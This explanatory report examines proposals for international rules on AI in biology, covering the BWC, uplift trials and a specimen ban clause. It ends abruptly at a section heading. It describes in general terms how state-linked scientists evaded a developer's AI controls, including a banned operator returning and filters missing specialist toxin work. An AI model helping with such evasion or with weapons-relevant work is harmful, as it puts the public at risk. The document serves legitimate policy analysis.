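# Proposals for international norms and oversight committees on AI in life-science research

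## AI in biology and the rules that already exist

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the scientific literature, predict the shapes of proteins, design new molecules and plan experiments. Some of these abilities could also help a government, a group or a person make a biological weapon, meaning a germ or biological poison spread on purpose to harm people, animals or plants. Scientists, AI companies, research institutes and governments have therefore proposed international rules for AI in the life sciences. Some want an explicit ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Others want committees of experts in AI, virology, bioethics and health security, or joint commitments by laboratories, companies and research funders.

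A treaty has outlawed biological weapons since 1975, and since 2004 the United Nations Security Council has required every state to outlaw them for private persons too. How much a new rule on AI in life-science research would add depends on what these older rules already cover.

### Three kinds of AI system

Developers train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks, including work in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review by an international group of researchers, found preliminary evidence that scientists use these models to compile literature reviews and to help design laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. An ordinary use would be a doctoral student asking a chatbot to summarise fifty papers on drug-resistant malaria.

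Biological design tools are narrower. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or whole genomes. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Drug researchers use the predicted shape to look for a place where a medicine could attach. All of this is in silico research, meaning it is done by computation, without physical biological material. The output is usually a structure or a sequence with little explanation, so users need some knowledge of biology to use it.

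The third kind is the AI agent. Bengio and colleagues use the term for general-purpose systems that act independently, use tools and interact with their surroundings to reach a goal. In a laboratory, the tools might include a search engine, a design tool and a robot that handles liquids. If a company makes a vaccine protein in yeast and wants a better yield, an agent could propose a mix of nutrients, send it to the robot, read the result and choose the next mix, with a scientist checking in occasionally.

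The boundaries between general-purpose models, design tools and agents are loose, which makes rules hard to draft. An agent is usually a general-purpose model with tools attached, which may include a design tool built by a university group in another country. A rule that applied only to chatbot companies would leave out that group. If the rule covered only design tools, it would miss the model that lets people with less training use them.

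### Dual-use research

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also be used to cause harm. A standard example is work on how an influenza virus adapts to a new host. It helps health agencies decide which strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare, but an attacker might also learn from it. Ordinary criminal law is of little use here because the researchers may intend no harm.

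Much of biology could be misused in some remote way, so specialists use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, cite a definition that limits it to life-science research whose products could be "directly misapplied to create a significant threat" to health, agriculture or the environment. They concede that this is still broad. The definition covers knowledge, information and technologies as well as physical products, so an AI model that comes out of a biology project could fall within it. Deciding what counts as "directly" and "significant" takes judgement, and most of the proposed committees would exist to make that judgement.

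The same paper distinguishes biosafety, the effort to prevent accidental releases of germs and toxins, from biosecurity, the effort to prevent deliberate ones. The proposals on AI mainly concern biosecurity.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The oldest of the rules still in force is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It entered into force on 8 February 1928, according to *1925 Geneva Protocol*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Its operative clause, reproduced in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), extends an existing ban on poison gas to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The parties accepted the obligation only "as between themselves". A state could lawfully develop and stockpile such weapons, provided it did not use them in war against another party.

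Customary law has since filled part of that gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons* treats the ban on use as customary law that binds all states and non-state armed groups, in both civil and international wars, whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) dealt with the warehouse. States could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. No earlier multilateral treaty had banned an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It is short, with only fifteen articles. Under Article I each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain two sorts of thing:

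- germs, other biological agents and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes";
- any weapon, device or delivery system built to spread them in war or for another hostile end.

The treaty's list of prohibited acts does not include use, but a state can hardly use a weapon it may not make or hold, and UNODA counts use among the things the treaty "effectively" prohibits.

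The first of the two items contains the general-purpose criterion, under which legality depends on what an agent is for and on the type and quantity held, not on a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a state that grows the same bacteria by the tonne, with no medical programme that could need them, is in breach. The criterion applies whether the agent is natural or new, because Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

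That phrase matters for AI. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding, researchers at institutions in the Netherlands and Germany, argue that the BWC needs no new definition of a biological weapon. The current one already covers a pathogen designed with AI, they say, because the pathogen is still a biological agent and its purpose still determines whether the treaty bans it. This is persuasive for the finished weapon. A list drawn up in 1972 would have been out of date within a decade or two, and states would have had to renegotiate it each time the science advanced.

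Bijl and colleagues also describe how this openness lets states disagree about what the BWC covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, from aircraft. At the BWC meetings that followed, delegations could not agree on whether an insect counts as a biological weapon, and Denmark and the Netherlands held that it does not. States may find it even harder to agree on how to treat a genome that exists only as a computer file.

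### The other articles of the BWC

Under Article III, parties undertake not to transfer biological weapons to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce anyone "in any way" to make or acquire them. Novossiolova and colleagues treat this article as one of the foundations of export control, because a state has to know what its companies sell abroad to keep that promise.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires each party to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty does not take effect in domestic law by itself, so a legislature or government has to act, though it has wide freedom in how it does so. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide for states considering membership, notes that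 the BWC, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not require a party to set up a national authority to administer the rules and monitor compliance.

Four further articles come up in later proposals. In the outline that UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* gives, their subjects are:

- Article V: consultation and cooperation among parties when a problem arises.
- Article VI: complaints to the Security Council about a suspected breach.
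- Article VII: help for a party that a violation has exposed to danger.
- Article X: exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

Many developing countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention partly because Article X promised access to biotechnology. Any scheme that restricts who may use a model or a dataset will therefore meet the objection that it breaks that promise.

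Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). UNODA's toolkit, updated in April 2026, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the Geneva office that services the treaty, both count 189 parties. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the UN offices that work with the treaty, and the toolkit names every state still outside it: Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

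### Resolution 1540 and private actors

The BWC does not mention terrorists, companies or lone scientists. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to address this omission. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It binds all UN members, including states outside the BWC such as Israel and Chad, because the Council adopted it under the part of the UN Charter that allows it to impose obligations on every member.

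The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. That takes in a terrorist cell, and on its face also a company or a university laboratory doing something that no state has lawfully authorised. States have three main duties toward such actors:

- They must give no support to any non-state actor that tries to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons.
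- They must adopt and enforce effective laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of those things, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also reach people who attempt it, take part as accomplices, assist or pay for it.
- They must keep domestic controls over the production, use, storage and transport of related materials, so that nobody diverts them.

The resolution's wording on assistance is probably its most useful part for AI. A person who knowingly used a model to help a terrorist group design a weapon would be assisting a forbidden act, and a state whose criminal law did not cover that person would not be meeting the resolution's requirements. It is much less clear that the wording covers a company that releases a capable model to millions of people, one of whom later misuses it. Criminal laws against assistance commonly require some knowledge or intent regarding the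 crime, and such a company could usually say it had neither.

### What the existing rules leave open

The BWC has no body that can visit a laboratory, take samples or demand records, and negotiations on a protocol that would have provided for checks collapsed in 2001. Bijl and colleagues call the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, the treaty's critical weakness. When Russia alleged in 2022 that the United States was backing biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, other governments on the Security Council rejected the charge as disinformation, but the BWC had no inspectors to send. The treaty's funding is also small. UNODA estimates that Israel would contribute 11,922 US dollars if it joined, and Chad would contribute 64 dollars.

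Parties agree to report each year on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. UNODA's list of these subjects has no heading for AI models or biological datasets.

The BWC's lack of inspectors does not show that the treaty has failed. Richard Guthrie, who follows the meetings in Geneva, acknowledges in his daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification. But he points out that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. That is hard to prove, since nobody can observe the past half-century without the treaty.

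A second gap is that the BWC and Resolution 1540 place their duties on states, so they affect a company that trains an AI model only through the law of the country where it works. Both instruments leave the details to each government. Neither specifically requires governments to have models tested before release, to license developers or to make a company report that its model has become dangerously good at virology. Countries can therefore comply with both instruments whether they supervise their AI companies closely or not at all.

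The third gap is software and data, where the general-purpose criterion itself is harder to apply. Article I covers agents, toxins and the equipment designed to use them for hostile ends. A general-purpose model is none of these. A state that used one to develop a weapon would still breach Article I, because the ban on developing weapons does not depend on the instrument. But the model itself is lawful, and so is a dataset of viral genomes. The criterion works on physical agents partly because quantity is evidence of purpose, since no vaccine programme needs a tonne of anthrax. Quantity is not evidence with software, because one copy of a model is as useful as a thousand, and nearly everyone who holds a copy has a peaceful reason to. Anyone can run and alter an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and no authority knows who has done so.

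Export controls go somewhat further. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that had 43 members when Novossiolova and colleagues wrote in 2021, has its participants require licences to export certain biological equipment and "related technology and software". This is a limited precedent for controlling code, because most states do not belong to the group and export licences do not restrict domestic use.

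### Norms, agreements and committees

People who call for "international rules" on AI and biology can mean very different things. A norm is a shared standard of conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. The ban on using disease as a weapon is a norm that is also law. BWC parties have also encouraged scientists to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which are norms without legal force. A scientist who ignores such a code may lose the respect of colleagues and perhaps a job, but breaks no law by doing so. Norms are quick to write and can reach people whom no treaty addresses directly.

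A binding agreement, such as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), creates legal obligations for those who join it, usually states. These obligations may not be enforced; the BWC, for example, has no inspectors. Creating legal obligations also requires slow negotiation, often by consensus, so one or two governments can hold up the rest.

Committees differ chiefly in whether they can stop work they object to or only give an opinion that others may ignore. The scientific advisory mechanism that BWC parties are now negotiating would be advisory, with experts serving in their own capacity and reporting to governments. The parties' next session is set for 7–11 December 2026. Hospitals and universities have long had committees that can refuse research on human beings, and in many countries a drug trial cannot enrol volunteers until an ethics committee has approved it.

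The committee in that case can stop a trial because, without its approval, the law forbids the trial, the hospital will not host it, or the funder will not pay for it. The members' expertise alone would not stop it. An international committee on AI and biology would need similar power over the work, through national law, research funding, or control of the models and laboratories, before its refusal could stop a project.

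## What the evidence says about AI and biological weapons

Neither the BWC nor Resolution 1540 specifically requires governments to supervise AI models. How much that matters depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with AI over what they could achieve without it. Uplift will vary between users. A student who has never held a pipette lacks almost everything a weapon-maker needs, a trained virologist lacks much less, and a state laboratory may already have the staff, equipment and germs. A rule that stops chatbots from teaching the student would hardly affect the state laboratory, so it matters whom each study tested.

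### Novices in the laboratory

Most early studies of uplift asked people to write plans or look things up. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had people work in a laboratory instead. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter out dangerous requests.

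The participants worked alone, four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding in the chatbot group and 55.3% in the other. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Chatbot users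 also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double the chance. This was not the analysis they had registered in advance, which is a reason to give it less weight.

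The chat transcripts help explain the result. Hong and colleagues found that the models could give workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Chatbot users placed their first orders for materials sooner than the other group but ordered the right materials about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. That is plausible for skills such as keeping a culture sterile, which are easier to learn by watching. Beginners are also unlikely to notice when a confident answer is wrong.

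These results do not show that the chatbots were safe. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are evidence against a very large effect from those models on people like the participants. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone could make a virus alone, because the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

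The trial also does not cover the models of 2026. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released considerably stronger models since. Users have had more practice, and agents can now operate specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Estimates of how much a larger effect would matter are guesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their judgment calls for some caution because the experts and forecasters surveyed had overestimated both the success rates and the help from AI before the results came out. They had expected 27% of the chatbot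 group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks.

### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with chatbots outscored them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

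The way people used the models helps explain the gap between this result and the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that participants generally deferred to the model's suggestions, and only 12% rated help in finding errors as its most useful contribution. Deferring to a model that is usually right works well on a written test, but in a laboratory one wrong reagent can delay the work by a week.

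AI companies also run trials of this kind before they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which ten people used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but nobody carried out a plan in a laboratory.

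Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers material uplift to novices, which is more than the test can support. The company acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain, that one participant's result was an outlier, and that written plans do not capture laboratory skill. All 20 participants had an AI model, so the trial could compare the two models but could not measure what either adds to an internet search. The comparison is still useful for deciding whether to release Beam, since a model that helps no more than one already available may add little to the danger, but it does not show how dangerous the available model is.

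### Trained biologists

People who argue for new rules often say that AI models now outperform virologists with doctorates. The claim comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025). The most quoted form of the result, as given by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), is that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

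A troubleshooting question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what to do. Much of the answer usually comes from experience and colleagues and seldom appears in textbooks, so a high score is evidence of useful knowledge. But the 94% figure ranks a model against people and does not measure uplift, which is how much more a virologist can do with the model than without it. Hong and colleagues point out that the test also leaves out manual skill and long projects, and that experts write its questions in technical language. A novice may not know enough to ask such questions.

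Several large AI companies use *ABC-Bench*, a test of AI agents that comes closer to actual work. Its tasks combine biology with software and require agents to use tools over several steps. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts on these tasks (*ABC-Bench*, 2026). The researchers also had one OpenAI model write instructions for a liquid-handling robot in a real laboratory, and the robot assembled DNA.

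The robot matters because it supplies the manual skill that beginners lack, and DNA assembly was one of the tasks at which Hong's novices mostly failed. But someone has to own the robot, stock it and notice when the result is wrong, and the people best placed to do that already work in a well-equipped laboratory. The reported scores also leave out questions that a model refused to answer. They therefore measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, which may be more than the public can get from it.

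No trial of trained biologists has been as large as the one with novices. This is a serious gap, because experts can catch a model's mistakes and need less help to begin with. A small gain for a skilled team could matter more than a large one for people who would fail anyway.

### Design tools and AI-written genomes

Biological design tools raise a different concern, that AI might help create new biological agents. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these genomes produced working viruses in the laboratory. Specialists chose, built and tested the designs. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors hope to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The result does not show that a model could write a working genome for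 a virus that infects humans.

So far, the need for specialists to run biological tools has been a form of protection. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined whether AI agents could weaken that protection by running the tools for users. Of the seven leading models tested, many scored near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, such as designing a protein, but every model did worse when the question described a realistic project.

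The agents could also operate two design tools, though most did so inconsistently and often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably improve the results, so even a knowledgeable user would find it hard to predict what instructions an agent needs. This unreliability helps defenders for now, but it comes from errors in ordinary software work, where AI models have been improving quickly.

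Lee and colleagues also found that the leading closed-weight models, which users can access only through the developer's service, often refused tasks involving viral proteins or were stopped by a filter. A developer cannot enforce such a refusal once it has published a model's weights. RAND cites a count of more than 1,100 design tools released worldwide since 2019. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent and a design tool together may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. If so, safety-testing a chatbot alone could miss part of the risk.

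### Scientists linked to states

Laboratory studies cannot show who is trying to use AI for dangerous work. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published some evidence on this in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that, in the company's view, could support the development of biological weapons. The company's observations need to be distinguished from its interpretation of them.

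| Subject | What Anthropic observed | What Anthropic inferred or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | A request for help with a grant application to enhance the virus, with the work planned at a military research institute. A filter blocked the request. | Later documents meant that the research had gone beyond a proposal. |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks on planning experiments and analysing data, all with older and weaker models. | The help was mainly clerical, and the researchers probably had samples of the virus. |
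| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, which Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour. The stated aim involved weakening a virus. | The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus. |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones, in a state-supported programme with the declared aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. | The system could also produce harmful compounds. |
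| Toxins and a viral protein | Redesign work for a national research programme. The user told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. | The work could lead to medicines or to poisons. |

Anthropic did not report finding a weapon or a stated plan to make one. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using Claude for dual-use work and evading the company's controls to do so, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

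Evasion is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected in every case that the researchers had government or military links in a restricted country, or had deliberately hidden who and where they were. But Anthropic does not serve China, Iran or Russia, so a biologist there who wants Claude's help with a vaccine also has to hide. The request for vague progress reports is stronger evidence, although researchers may have commercial or political reasons for secrecy. Whether someone had violated a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would depend on their purpose, which these records leave unclear.

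No outside body has published a check of the cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries because, it says, exposure could harm people it does not accuse of anything. It says it shared findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities and other AI companies. Press coverage does not independently confirm the cases, since reporters relied on the company's account and sometimes misstated it. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* takes a caveat that Anthropic wrote about its laboratory evaluations and applies it to the five cases.

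The company also has an interest in how readers interpret the cases, because it uses them to argue for trusted-user programmes. Even so, some of what it disclosed is unflattering. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request returned within days of being banned. Anthropic's filter did not block most of the toxin work because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new compounds.

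### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for models that can give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and with new ones (CB-2). By the company's own assessment, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A threshold finding is partly a decision about how to act under uncertainty. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections against help with weapons and called the step precautionary. It had not shown that a novice could build a weapon with the model. Its tests at the time clearly indicated that its models were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic says the evidence no longer supports that conclusion for its current models.

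Developers choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas Reflection drew a reassuring conclusion from 20 written plans. Two companies could therefore report different levels of risk for equally capable models, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the models or the standards differed.

### What would settle the disagreement

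Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, thinks current chatbots add relatively little risk. The laboratory trial gives some support to this view for novices, at least with 2025 models. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who worked on biological threats, is more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he says Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and he wants only trusted researchers to have access to the most capable models.

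The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Weber is mainly worried about states, and if he is right about their programmes, even a modest acceleration would be worth preventing. But we can't infer from the existence of a weapons programme how much a chatbot would add to it. In the bird flu case, Anthropic itself estimated that Claude's contribution was limited. We also can't judge from the poor results of undergraduates in Boston how much a chatbot would help a military institute with trained virologists.

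Better trials could narrow the disagreement about novices and trained biologists. They would need to test current models on laboratory work, with a comparison group without AI and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. Some participants should be experienced biologists, and some should have AI agents connected to design tools. If experienced teams completed work with AI that similar teams could not complete without it, Endy's view would be hard to maintain. If they only wrote their reports faster, the case for tight restrictions would weaken. Reflection says that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

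Nobody can run a randomised trial on a secret weapons programme, so evidence about states will have to come from intelligence work and from companies' records of how people use their models. Independent reviewers with access to the records behind Anthropic's five cases could judge whether Claude gave the scientists ideas they lacked or mostly edited their writing.

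## A ban on using AI to make biological weapons

Hardly any government would defend using AI to make biological weapons, so governments could ban it without first agreeing on how much AI helps. But they have already outlawed the weapons, so a ban on one way of making them may add little.

### Whom the proposals would bind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the idea of a ban with the UN Security Council by video link on 23 September 2026, at a meeting France convened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that he urged members to begin with limited agreements, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons. These were agreements that every member state could support, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also made broader requests for evaluation systems that keep pace with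 AI and common global standards for testing models.

Press accounts describe the ban in a single phrase, without draft wording, so its legal form is open. A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would bind every UN member at once and could order governments to pass laws, while a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Amodei's example of misuse, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, was "bioterrorists". They would not be parties to an agreement between states, so it would reach them only if it obliged governments to act against people and companies.

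Earlier in September, Amodei seems to have had a smaller agreement in mind. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile post on a personal blog, quotes an unnamed news report as saying he hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on the ban when they met later that month. The sourcing is weak, though the report is consistent with what he told the Council soon afterwards. Such an agreement would bind two governments, perhaps only politically, but it could still cover much of the industry because most of the companies that build the most capable models fall under the jurisdiction of one or the other.

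Amodei's essays of the same autumn deal mainly with companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes three steps for slowing AI development, and leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last of them, "to the extent this is possible". In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of legislation for developers of the most capable models. It has five principles:

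- risk assessment requirements;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies;
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement;
- pacing the frontier of AI as a whole.

None of the five is a ban on making weapons. They are relevant to biological weapons because, as Amodei writes, whether someone can misuse an AI system to build one depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He was more specific in June, calling for mandatory testing for several risks, including biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). National law would impose these duties on AI companies, and a company could violate them even if nobody ever tried to make a weapon with its model.

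Academic proposals go further than Amodei's ban. In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) call for binding international agreements on AI that would cover AI-enabled biological threats and dual-use research, including gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. Member states would have to regulate and oversee the new technologies as well as renounce their misuse. The agreements would be modular so that countries could adopt them step by step, and would include procedures for settling disputes and recognising one another's enforcement actions.

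The proposal came out of a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts, 13 in this case, over several rounds to see where they agree. The panel sketched policy recommendations in a workshop and the researchers later worked out the details, so the treaty design is more the researchers' own proposal than a finding of the study. Sabra and colleagues concede that strengthening international treaties will be the hardest part of their programme.

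### What Article I already forbids

Because of the general-purpose criterion, a state party that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already breach the BWC. The parties confirmed this reading in the final declaration of their 2011 review conference, which applies Article I to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields of science. A ban worded like Amodei's phrase would therefore repeat an obligation that 189 states have already accepted.

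A ban would add more for the eight states outside the BWC. Resolution 1540 and customary law already bind them in part, but they have made no full treaty commitment against developing or holding biological weapons themselves. A new Security Council resolution could impose that obligation, which would be worthwhile but would have very little to do with AI.

Sabra and colleagues report broad agreement among published reviews that the BWC, Resolution 1540 and the European Union's export rules for dual-use goods do not yet adequately address digital biological design and AI. This can be true even though Article I settles whether a state may develop a weapon with AI, because the article does not settle who must test a model, check its users or keep records before anyone has a weapon. Most of the practical work of prevention happens at that stage.

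### What a new text could add

The largest addition would be duties on companies. Governments could each agree to require developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities, keep certain safeguards in place and report serious incidents. Shared requirements would address a common complaint from companies that strict rules in one country only drive business to countries with lax ones.

A new text could also settle whether designing a biological weapon without building it is banned. Article I forbids a party to "develop" agents for hostile ends, but the treaty does not define the word or mention research. On a natural reading, a military laboratory that designs a pathogen on a computer, intending to use it as a weapon, has begun to develop it. If another state accused the laboratory's government of a violation, the government could answer that the laboratory had only done research.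 A sentence stating that development includes computational design would rule out that defence.

A ban would add less for non-state users, because Resolution 1540 already requires governments to outlaw their work on biological weapons, including attempts. But countries differ on when preparation becomes an attempt, so a person who has a design but no laboratory may be guilty of an attempt in one country and not in another. An internationally agreed offence would reduce these differences and make it easier for one country to prosecute or extradite someone who had used a model hosted in another.

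A shared definition of a biological weapon would help with disputes like the one over whether an insect can be one. Parties could declare that a genome file or a trained model counts as a prohibited item if someone made it for a hostile purpose. They would have less need to define AI, because if the offence is making a weapon, the act is unlawful whether the program involved was a large language model or an old statistical package. A definition of AI becomes important when the term triggers a separate duty, such as a requirement to test or register a system, because developers then need to know whether the duty applies to them.

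A special ban for AI could also weaken the Biological Weapons Convention. A state accused of using some other new technique might argue that the convention does not cover that technique without a similar addition. Drafters could guard against this by stating that the new text only confirms Article I.

The choice of forum could affect whether China and Russia support a ban. In a 2021 joint statement, reposted in German by CoopTV as *Erklärung Chinas und der Russischen Föderation zur Stärkung des Übereinkommens* (2021), they declared that other mechanisms should not duplicate the functions of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). They asked instead for a legally binding protocol to the BWC with an effective verification mechanism, and blamed the United States for ending earlier talks on one. Both governments could cite the statement to oppose a separate AI treaty, and might more readily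 accept a declaration by the BWC parties.

### A specimen clause and four cases

The following sentence is an illustration only. No government or organisation has proposed it.

> No party shall use an AI system to design, develop or make a biological agent or toxin for a non-peaceful purpose. Each party shall make it a crime for anyone under its jurisdiction to do so or to knowingly help someone else do so.

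Suppose a state defence laboratory studying avian influenza uses an AI agent to work out which strains are most likely to spread among people, so that the army can stock the right vaccine. Both the clause and the BWC allow this. If the laboratory wanted the same answer to choose a strain for an attack, it would breach both. Someone who could read every exchange with the model might see the same requests in either case. The bird flu records that Anthropic described have this problem. To establish the laboratory's purpose, an investigator would need evidence from outside the AI system, such as plans for spreading the virus or the discovery that the vaccine programme did not exist.

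Suppose a vaccine company uses a biological design tool to alter a viral protein so that its vaccine produces a stronger immune response. Because its purpose is peaceful, the company commits no offence under the specimen clause. A clause that banned using AI to modify any virus on a list would be easier to enforce, because a prosecutor would not have to prove intent, but the company would then need an exemption for ordinary work. The specimen clause protects legitimate research, but an offence under it is hard to prove against anyone with a plausible cover story.

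The clause changes the law most clearly for a person who computes a harmful design but never makes it, because it covers design as such. If the person wanted a weapon, the crime is complete when the design exists, and prosecutors need not show that the person ordered DNA or rented a laboratory. A researcher who generated the same design to check whether a DNA supplier would detect it has a peaceful purpose and commits no crime. The case of a student who did it out of curiosity is less clear, because curiosity is not hostile but a court might doubt the explanation. Sabra and colleagues note that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and courts there might well resist an offence that consists of calculation. Police would also rarely learn of a design that someone produced at home with an open-weight model, so prosecutors would probably use the offence mainly against people already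 suspected of something else.

**The company whose model answered the request** is not covered by the clause if it did not know what the user was doing, because the clause applies only to those who knowingly help. If its staff had read the conversation, understood it and left the account open, a prosecutor would have a case. Deleting the word "knowingly" would make any developer a criminal whenever a user deceived it, including a university group that published an open-weight tool years earlier and does not know who runs it.

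It would be better to give companies a separate duty to test their models and take reasonable precautions. A company would then be responsible for its own carelessness, not for the user's crime. But this duty would need a standard for what is "reasonable", and developers currently choose their own thresholds for dangerous biological ability. Governments would have to agree on a firmer standard, and one of the main objections to an agreement concerns this step.

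### The argument that agreement is premature

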